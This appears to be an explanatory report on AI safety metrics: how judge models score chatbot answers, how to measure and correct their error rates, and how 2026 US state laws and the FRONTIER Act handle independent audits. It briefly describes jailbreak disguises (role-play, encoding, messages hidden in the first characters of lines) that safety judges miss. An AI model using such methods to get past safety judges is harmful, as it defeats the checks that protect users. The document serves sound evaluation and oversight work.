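# Requiring multiple evaluators, calibration disclosure and independent verification for AI safety metrics

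## What the three requirements would ask for

A safety metric is a number reported as evidence of how safe an AI model is. Most are percentages. Testers send the model a few hundred or a few thousand requests, many of which it should refuse, and count the harmful answers. Companies that train large language models, the software behind chatbots, publish these figures in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the primary metric on difficult conversations is a "safe completion rate", the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. Anthropic reports how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and also how often it refuses benign ones, since a model that refused everything would score very well on the first measure.

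At this volume, another language model usually decides which answers count as harmful. The company that built the model being tested also tends to run the test. Most of the evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 come from Anthropic, and outside testers supplied the rest. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that developers therefore largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

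A regulator could change this arrangement in three ways. It could require more than one evaluator, so that no safety figure depends on a single judgement. It could require calibration disclosure, so that whoever reports a figure also publishes how often the evaluator behind it errs. Or it could require independent verification, in which a party the developer does not control checks the results. A few US states have begun to write independent verification into law.

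### How a safety metric comes about

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe C-SafeQA, a Chinese-language safety test they built, in enough detail for a reader to follow one metric from start to finish. They broke an internal safety policy into 269 specific risks and wrote a question and a statement for each, making 538 prompts. They then disguised those prompts in 21 ways, such as role-play, encoding and scrambled text, to produce another 8,877.

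The choice of prompts alone can change the result a great deal. The four models under test gave unsafe answers to between 0.9% and 3.4% of the plain prompts and to between 12% and 30% of the disguised ones, so an evaluator who used only the plain prompts would have reported an unsafe rate roughly a tenth as high. OpenAI deliberately built its prompts around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A tester who sampled ordinary traffic would presumably find a much lower error rate.

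Evaluators also differ in how they collect a model's answers. Yang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, disabled outside filters where they could, and collected one answer per prompt. Anthropic keeps several snapshots of a model from different points in training, as well as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and by default it reports results for the final snapshot with safeguards in place. OpenAI ran its difficult conversations without the system-level safeguards that surround Astra in production, to see the underlying behaviour. Each choice is sensible, but a percentage measured with filters on describes something different from one measured with them off.

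A scoring protocol then has to turn each answer into a verdict. It consists of the judge, its instructions, the rubric, the scale and the threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five public tests that all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies but have scoring protocols with little in common. HarmEval's judge flags an answer that raises an ethical concern. JailbreakBench's checks for specific harmful details. StrongREJECT's combines refusal with how specific and convincing the answer is. HEx-PHI's grades compliance from 1 to 5, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell set the threshold at 4. ForbiddenQuestions' judge flags almost anything that resembles an answer, so its protocol rated 97% of one set of answers unsafe, while JailbreakBench's rated about 12% of the same set unsafe.

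Even calculating the final rate involves deciding which answers to count. Yang and colleagues allow a third label, "disputed", for answers that reviewers could not settle, and they leave those answers out of the rate. This hardly affects the result for the whole test, because only 465 of 37,660 answers are disputed. It matters a lot for prompts that ask for the answer in code, which produced 187 unsafe, 1,750 safe and 215 disputed answers. Leaving out the disputed answers gives an unsafe rate of just under 10% for these prompts, while counting them as unsafe gives nearly 19%.

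Evaluators also change over time. OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and advises readers generally not to compare the new scores with those in earlier system cards.

### Two senses of "evaluator"

People use "evaluator" to mean either an automated judge or an evaluating organisation, and each of the three requirements changes depending on which is meant. An automated judge is a language model or classifier that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. An evaluating organisation is a company, nonprofit or government body that designs or runs the tests and picks the judge. Human raters do the same work as an automated judge, but more slowly, and testers often check automated judges against human labels.

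For judges, the requirement for more than one evaluator means scoring the same answers with two or more judges whose errors do not share the same causes (evaluator diversity). Using more judges does not guarantee this diversity. Yang and colleagues scored their answers with seven judges from several developers, and all seven caught less harm when the prompt hid a message in the first characters of successive lines. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of judge reliability, accordingly measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from each judge's accuracy.

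A second judge can also help identify answers that a human should review. *Penumbra* (2026) used 77 answers at three levels of difficulty. One judge's stated confidence was nearly the same on the clear cases (0.935) as on the borderline ones (0.928), but the rate of disagreement between two separately prompted judges rose from zero to 9%. With so few answers, 9% of the borderline cases is only a few disagreements, so the result is only suggestive. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, builds a monitoring system that triggers human review when specialised judges disagree.

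Applied to organisations, the requirement means that two bodies test the same model, each with its own prompts, access and scoring protocol. This gives the developer less room to steer the result, but any difference between the two figures is much harder to explain because every step of the process varies at once. If both organisations use the same off-the-shelf judge, both sets of scores will contain that judge's errors.

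Calibration disclosure suits judges better than whole organisations. Testers can give a judge a thousand answers with trusted labels and count its mistakes. An organisation's overall error rate mostly can't be measured, because no one has a thousand models whose true safety is known. In practice, the requirement would apply to the judges and raters that each organisation uses.

Independent verification of a judge could require only that an outsider relabel a sample of answers. For an organisation's results, the verifier is a second organisation, which US bills and laws call an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Kalkar and colleagues describe IVOs as "licensed, independent, expert-led". They would tie every finding to the version, purpose, users and setting that the IVO examined, so an updated model would need a new examination and a finding from one workplace would not apply to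 another.

### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

Calibration here means measuring an evaluator's error rates against trusted reference labels. (Forecasters use the same word for whether events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, which is a different matter.) Suppose human raters and an automated judge label the same 100 answers, with these invented results:

| | Humans: unsafe | Humans: safe | Total |
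| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: unsafe | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Judge: safe | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The judge's unsafe rate is 24%, compared with the humans' 20%, because it raised eight false alarms and missed four unsafe answers. With only four false alarms, its unsafe rate would have matched the humans' even though it missed a fifth of the unsafe answers.

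The judge and the humans agree on 88 answers out of 100, which sounds better than it is. Most answers are safe, so two raters who labelled at random, in the same proportions, would agree often too. Kappa removes that part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.24 × 0.20 for "unsafe" plus 0.76 × 0.80 for "safe", or 0.656 in total. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on a standard test of which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and found that a judge with "85% agreement" there has a kappa of about 0.48.

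Real judges can be far worse than the one in the table. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless, which raises the reported rate. Three small general-purpose language models caught 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers. The last one still matched the human labels on 57% of all answers, so a developer who published only its overall accuracy would have hidden that it missed nearly all the harmful ones.

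Benchmark makers have published figures of this kind for some time. *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports agreement, false-positive and false-negative rates for six candidate judges on 300 labelled examples, which its makers used to choose their judge. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) checked a panel of judges against human labels and reported that language-model judges tended to flag safe answers as unsafe.

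Error rates are only as reliable as the reference labels behind them, and "trusted" labels can be produced in many ways. For C-SafeQA, three strong language models first labelled each answer. When all three agreed, their label was kept, and human experts inspected a random 20% of those cases. When they split two to one, a fourth model was consulted and the experts inspected 40%. When all three differed, the experts inspected 80%. This is a reasonable way to use scarce expert time, but it means that most of the labels Yang and colleagues used to measure seven judges came from other models. A useful disclosure therefore has to include how the labels were produced.

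The calibration disclosure also has to be dated and name the judge's version. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that newer models give hedged or partial answers, so a judge may end up grading answers unlike those it was validated on. They would have developers report the whole configuration, including the judge's version and prompt, the threshold and the calibration evidence.

### Reliability and validity

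A judge that labels every answer safe would always agree with itself and with a second judge of the same kind. On the 100 answers above, it would match the humans 80% of the time, with a specificity of 100%, a sensitivity of zero and a kappa of zero. Measurement specialists would call it reliable, because repeated or parallel measurements agree, but not valid, because it does not measure harm.

Real judges show milder forms of the same defect. Norman and colleagues found two that reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers based on whether they appeared first or second. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes a 2026 experiment that tested seven judges on small edits to a text. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the substance, for instance by making a claim broader or more certain. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their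 judgments when only the style changed, but 0.319 for changing them when the substance did.

Agreement among several judges doesn't establish that they are right. *aiXamine* (2026), a platform for safety testing, scored its full suite with two general-purpose judges and presents their near-perfect agreement as validation, but this shows only that the results don't depend on which of those two judges did the scoring. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four language-model judges were all more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same 50 answers, and pooling the judges' votes did not fix that. Requiring a unanimous vote looked better, but the sample was too small to settle it.

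Disagreement is more informative in one respect, because if two judges give opposite verdicts under the same rubric, at least one of them is wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) documents many such conflicts between judges given the same input. The experiment used no reference answers, so its results can't be used to determine which judge was right.

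### How deep a check can go

"Independent verification" can range from checking records to reassessing the whole safety case. In its most limited form, an outsider confirms that the developer followed its own procedures, meaning that it ran the tests it promised, on the version it named, before the release. The outsider needs records and perhaps some interviews, and does not judge whether the tests were good.

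A more demanding check is to reproduce the reported numbers, which depends heavily on what the developer releases. Yang and colleagues published every prompt and answer with its label and the raw output of all seven judges, so anyone can recompute their percentages and catch arithmetic errors. But they kept the internal policy and the labelling pipeline private, so outsiders can't rebuild the reference labels. Maple and colleagues withhold their exact attack prompts, which could help real attackers, and reserve the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

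The deepest check is whether the tests and safeguards are adequate. A developer can follow its procedures and report its results correctly but still use a test that is too easy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" only for confirming specific claims and "audit" for a wider process that also judges systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to define their own metrics as well as validate the company's. But Kalkar and colleagues say IVOs should apply criteria set by lawmakers and should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation.

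Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels according to how much the auditor takes on trust, which is separate from the audit's depth. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

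The three requirements make most sense together. Suppose one judge puts a model's unsafe rate at 24% and another puts it at 12%. Without error rates for both, nobody can tell whether the first raises false alarms or the second misses harm, and averaging them to 18% hides the disagreement without resolving it. Published error rates would help, but a developer that chooses the reference labels can make its judge look as accurate as it wants, so someone outside has to relabel a sample. A verifier who only reruns the developer's judge on the developer's stored answers will get 24% again, including any false alarms.

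## What laws and bills require as of December 2026

American lawmakers have addressed independent verification but mostly not multiple evaluators or calibration disclosure. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. New York, like California's first frontier law, relies on developers' own disclosures, and Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of the states. None of these texts plainly requires a second evaluator or published error rates, although several contain clauses that a regulator could use to add those requirements.

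The state laws that bind developers concern "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower than everyday safety. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds the same definition in the Illinois, California and New York statutes. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents therefore matters under these laws, but many of the other metrics in a system card, such as how a chatbot responds to someone in distress, probably don't.

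### Disclosure without an audit

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, does not require audits. An earlier bill passed by the legislature, SB 1047 (2024), would have required audits and shutdown mechanisms and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Lawfare recounts that Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it amounted to a blanket restriction and didn't fit the pace of technical change, and then convened researchers and policy experts to advise on an alternative.

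California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also disclose their risk assessments and how much third-party evaluators were involved, as the Reason Foundation notes in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

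The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins call this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer could presumably comply by reporting that one outside group had spent a week on one test.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach. They argue that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to settle on good rules now, but that waiting is also dangerous. So the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. They call this a critical first step and add that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

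Verification looks like the weaker half. An official who reads that a model gave dangerous answers in 2% of cases can't check that figure without seeing the answers and knowing roughly how often the judge was wrong. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in the frameworks as an open question of implementation, and the frameworks could naturally include a description of each scoring protocol.

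New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law. Some of its duties are stricter, according to a comparison by Latham & Watkins. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and they must register with the state and renew every two years. Penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations. But like California, New York doesn't require an audit, and the comparison lists no duty to use a second evaluator or publish error rates.

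The law firm Cooley groups portions of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws, as regimes that generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Cooley sees the Illinois law as moving regulation from disclosure to verification.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers and the first to require an independent audit of them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the audit among a few additions to a template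 that the three states otherwise share.

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, again those above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. There is no state licence for auditors and no official list of them.

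The auditor must check whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the law, which requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and issue transparency reports. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and does so with a judge that misses nearly all the harmful answers. An auditor who checks only whether the developer kept its promises would find nothing wrong.

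Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers the whole section. An auditor could reasonably argue that checking compliance with this ban means checking whether the published figures are true, and would then want to relabel some answers. But the ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception gives developers a reason not to measure their judges' error rates, because a developer that has never done so may find it easier to plead good faith than one that did and published the flattering figure anyway.

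Limited access could also restrict what the auditor can check. The law grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law, but it doesn't specifically mention running the model. The developer may forbid note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions make sense for documents that describe how to get weapons advice from a chatbot, but they could make it harder to relabel answers. Relabelling a few hundred answers takes human raters or a second judge, and an auditor who can't take the answers away would have to bring the raters or the judge to the developer.

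The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also set out the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. An auditor who relabelled answers would presumably describe that as part of the methodology. Nothing requires the auditor to give the error rates of the developer's judges or its own judges.

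Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may make the same redactions, so state officials might see no more of the evidence than the public does.

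Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Violations include a company failing to have the audit done or failing to follow its own framework. Choosing a bad judge is a violation only if the framework promised a good one.

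With each new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of third-party evaluators. The report must be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", and a system card with this information is enough. The law also encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but states that it does not require them. Publishing a judge's error rates would be one such disclosure.

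### Auditors without a mandate in California and Virginia

California, by contrast, has regulated auditors before requiring audits. Governor Newsom approved both SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for both bills, describes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as standards and a registry that work together. Its summary makes the bills sound somewhat stronger than they are.

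*SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can become designated IVOs. Applicants must show their qualifications and submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant employs enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed party's control. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards. Designated IVOs must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes to their governance or funding.

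Under SB 813, nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI. Earlier versions would have given developers more reason to do so. The digests in CalMatters' record of *SB 813* (2026) describe a version in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. In the law as passed, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is only relevant evidence in such a case.

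Lawmakers also dropped a standards commission. In the version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced ones for safety. It could have decided what counts as an adequately tested judge. The Government Operations Agency can still include a similar standard in its criteria for IVOs, but those criteria will bind only auditors who want the designation.

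*AB 1405* (2026) regulates auditors more strictly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it doesn't cover every AI audit, as the Transparency Coalition's summary suggests. A private client could probably still hire an unregistered firm for a second opinion on a jailbreak test.

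AB 1405's clause on accuracy comes closer to calibration disclosure than anything else in the state laws. Each registered auditor must file a standard operating procedure that includes "a description of the basis for any claims" it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. The agency then publishes the registration information, which the auditor may redact to protect trade secrets. The clause applies only to auditors who make such claims. An auditor who advertises a judge as "95% accurate" would have to explain the basis for that figure, but wouldn't have to give sensitivity and specificity separately.

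An earlier draft of *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), which the legislation database AGORA collected in March 2026, was stricter. It required "documentation substantiating" claims about accuracy rather than a description of their basis. It also required auditors to describe their protocols in enough detail for a third party to assess whether the audits followed industry standards. Such documents might have let an outsider recalculate an error rate.

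The conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also can't assess its own work, which should stop an organisation from auditing a safety test it built for the same developer. Anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months can't be on the audit team. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only while they are working on the audit, whereas the March draft would have barred an auditor from taking one for 12 months after the audit.

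The auditor's report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. A warning that nobody had measured the judge's errors would fit there. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The two laws will matter to frontier developers mainly if California later adds an audit mandate to SB 53. An AI governance specialist told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards "more required or expected audits". While AB 1405 was in committee, the Business Software Alliance objected that auditing was still developing and costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

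Virginia is at an earlier stage, and its HB 797 currently imposes no requirements on developers or auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, the bill directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate and recommend legislation for licensing IVOs. The coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require two outside checks. In the text dated 22 July 2026, section 4(c) requires a yearly compliance audit that resembles the Illinois audit. Section 5 requires continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which would decide whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. No state law requires an outsider to make that decision.

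The compliance audit would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The rules on fees and financial interests closely follow those in Illinois, but the auditor would get access to personnel and systems as well as records. Unlike the Illinois audit, this one covers only compliance with the developer's own framework, so the auditor could not use the ban on misleading statements, as an Illinois auditor might.

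The IVO assessment would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO would probably struggle to make that judgement without knowing how many dangerous answers the tests had missed.

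A company large enough to fall under both requirements would need both an audit and a review by an IVO. One firm might be able to do both jobs, since the bill does not clearly forbid it. Even two separate firms would not amount to evaluator diversity, because the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, the IVO would check whether the framework was adequate, and both could rely on the same judge's scores.

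#### Licences and reports

To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would have to set out the IVO's proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry as a whole and that every element of the plan is adequate. The bill doesn't list error rates among the plan's contents, although an official who took this review seriously would ask how often the proposed judges are wrong.

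The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if technology had made its methods obsolete. This could help with the problem, raised by Khan and Hadfield-Menell, of judges grading answers unlike those they were validated on. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. The bill has no matching penalty for an IVO that reports problems where there are none, so an IVO worried about its licence would lean towards false alarms, though one worried about losing its client might lean towards overlooking problems.

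Each IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report before the government saw it. The report would have to describe the materials reviewed, the methods used and any limits on the IVO's ability to assess the developer. The lead assessor would have to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. A careful IVO would probably include its judge's error rates as part of the methods, but the bill's text might also allow a report that only names the judge.

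The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of that response. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier finding, it must send a supplemental report within seven days.

#### Repeating an assessment

Section 5(h) comes closest to providing for a second evaluator. It would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The Under Secretary could order the developer to obtain the assessment or order a licensed IVO to carry it out. The subsection also covers checks on whether the developer has made recommended corrections, and on new risks after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

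This power is discretionary and would normally be used after someone had become suspicious. The bill also doesn't require a different IVO or judge for the repeat work. But an Under Secretary could presumably ask for both, and an occasional repeat of this kind would cost far less than having two IVOs assess every developer.

#### Redactions, immunity and state law

A developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days. The permitted grounds for redaction include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last ground could limit calibration disclosure. If a developer uses the same classifier to score its tests and to block dangerous answers in its product, the share of harmful answers that the classifier misses also indicates how easily an attacker could get past it. The developer could reasonably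 argue for redacting that number.

The bill handles such disputes better than the Illinois law does. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could see the unredacted report and supporting materials on request, including any error rates withheld from the public. If either of them, or a participating state attorney general, thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it.

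Licensed IVOs would have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury that an IVO caused by wilful misconduct, which the injured party would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its obligations under the bill and the regulations would not count as having committed wilful misconduct. This immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter the business, but it also means that an IVO would rarely be held liable for carelessness about a judge's errors. The main sanction would be losing its licence, and the regulations would largely determine what it must do to keep it. The auditors who check compliance under section 4(c) would not have this immunity.

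False alarms could be expensive for developers too. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model. A provisional suspension can last up to 45 days and begin before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. The developer would want to know if the IVO's finding rested on a judge that often flags harmless answers.

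Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Risk transparency expressly includes disclosures about testing methods and results. On its face, the section would displace the audit duty in Illinois and most of the disclosure duties in all three states. California's rules for auditors might survive because they mostly bind auditors rather than developers.

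Illinois's act lets developers comply with a designated federal regime instead of the state's rules, provided that the federal regime requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The federal action that Latham & Watkins describe so far is weaker than that. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

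### Adding the missing requirements by rule

The FRONTIER Act would give a regulator the most discretion. Section 3(c)(3) requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for IVO assessments, and section 5(f)(2)(G) lets the regulations add to what each report must contain. The Under Secretary could use the second provision to require every report to name each automated judge and its version, give its sensitivity and specificity, and state who produced the reference labels. That would be nearly complete calibration disclosure, though redactions could still keep the information from the public.

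Section 3(c)(3) could support a rule requiring IVOs to use a diverse set of judges for important tests, because the clause is meant for rules about method. A rule requiring every developer to hire two IVOs would be harder to defend, because section 5 requires a developer to retain "an" IVO. The Under Secretary could partly achieve the same result by routinely using the power to order repeat assessments.

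Both rules would apply only to the very large developers. For the rest, the Under Secretary could use section 3(b), which calls for minimum requirements for frameworks. A framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it uses a third party to check. If the regulations required developers to commit in their frameworks to publishing error rates, the yearly compliance audit would test whether they had done so.

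In California, the Government Operations Agency may adopt any regulations reasonably necessary to carry out AB 1405. It could specify that an adequate "basis" for a claim about accuracy means error rates measured on independently labelled examples. It may also adopt further professional standards on competence, which could cover the use of more than one judge. However, licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules automatically satisfy that part of the law, so a new competence standard might not apply to the large accounting firms. The requirement to file an operating procedure has no such exemption, so it is the better place for a rule on error rates. The agency could also ask for these error rates from applicants under SB 813, who must already submit their metrics and methods.

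Illinois offers less, because the main sections of its act give no agency a general power to make rules about audits. The emergency management agency can decide what goes into the disclosure statement that large developers must file each year from January 2027, because the act requires "all the information required by the Agency". But the items the act itself lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a court might not accept that scoring protocols belong with them. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" offers a slower route. If auditors came to accept that a safety audit includes checking the judge against human labels, the Illinois audit would include it without any change to the law. The agency can also recommend amendments in the yearly reports it must produce from 2029.

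Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as it stands, Section 9 would leave states free to regulate how their own governments buy and use AI. A state could refuse to buy a model unless the developer published its judges' error rates and had a second organisation repeat the tests. This condition could cover not only catastrophic risk but also the everyday metrics that the frontier laws leave out.

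| Text | Status | More than one evaluator | Published error rates | Outside verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Not required; developers disclose third-party involvement | Not required | No audit |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Not required | Not required; IVOs summarise their methods each year | Voluntary |
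| California AB 1405 | Law; registration from January 2029 | Not required | Auditors describe the basis of any accuracy claims | Regulates auditors; no duty to hire one |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | None listed by Latham & Watkins | None listed by Latham & Watkins | No audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law ordering a study | None | None | Study of IVO licensing |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | Federal bill | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit of compliance |
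| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Federal bill | Officials may order a repeat assessment | Not required; reports state methods and limitations | IVO assesses adequacy at least every six months |

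## Statistical theory of calibration and of multiple evaluators

A regulator who wanted to require error rates or a panel of judges would need to know, for example, how many labelled answers make an error rate worth publishing and how many judges it takes to get an independent second opinion. Epidemiologists have worked with imperfect tests for decades, so most of the statistical theory already exists. It suggests that error rates are worth publishing but take many human labels to measure, and that extra judges add less information than their number implies.

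### Correcting a judge's score

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's answers as unsafe. Some of those answers really are unsafe and the rest are false alarms, so

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the second is the safe answers that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

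Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges. The paper covers correct and incorrect answers, but the algebra is the same for unsafe and safe ones. In the earlier invented table of 100 answers, the correction changes the judge's 24% to the humans' 20%.

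With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the 12% becomes 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. If the specificity is 0.90 instead, it becomes 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%. This five-point drop in specificity cuts the estimate by more than two-thirds, while a five-point drop in sensitivity, from 0.80 to 0.75, would only raise it from 9.3% to 10%. Specificity matters more here because most answers are safe, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

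Correcting for a judge's errors can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. Lee and colleagues show that a judge overstates the rate when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates it when the true rate is above that threshold. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the threshold is 20%. A model that gives unsafe answers 3% of the time would therefore look safer after the correction. But a judge that misses half of the unsafe answers and never flags a safe one always makes the model look too safe, and a developer using it has no commercial reason to publish the correction.

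The formula can also return a negative number. If the judge above flags only 3% of answers, the corrected rate is −2.7%, which means the judge raised fewer false alarms than its stated specificity implies. Analysts usually report such results as zero, but this isn't evidence that the model is perfectly safe, since the stated specificity may be wrong.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. The correction divides any error in its inputs by J, so correcting a poor judge's score can make it less accurate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting J with a confidence interval before anyone relies on a corrected figure, and making weaker claims when J is low.

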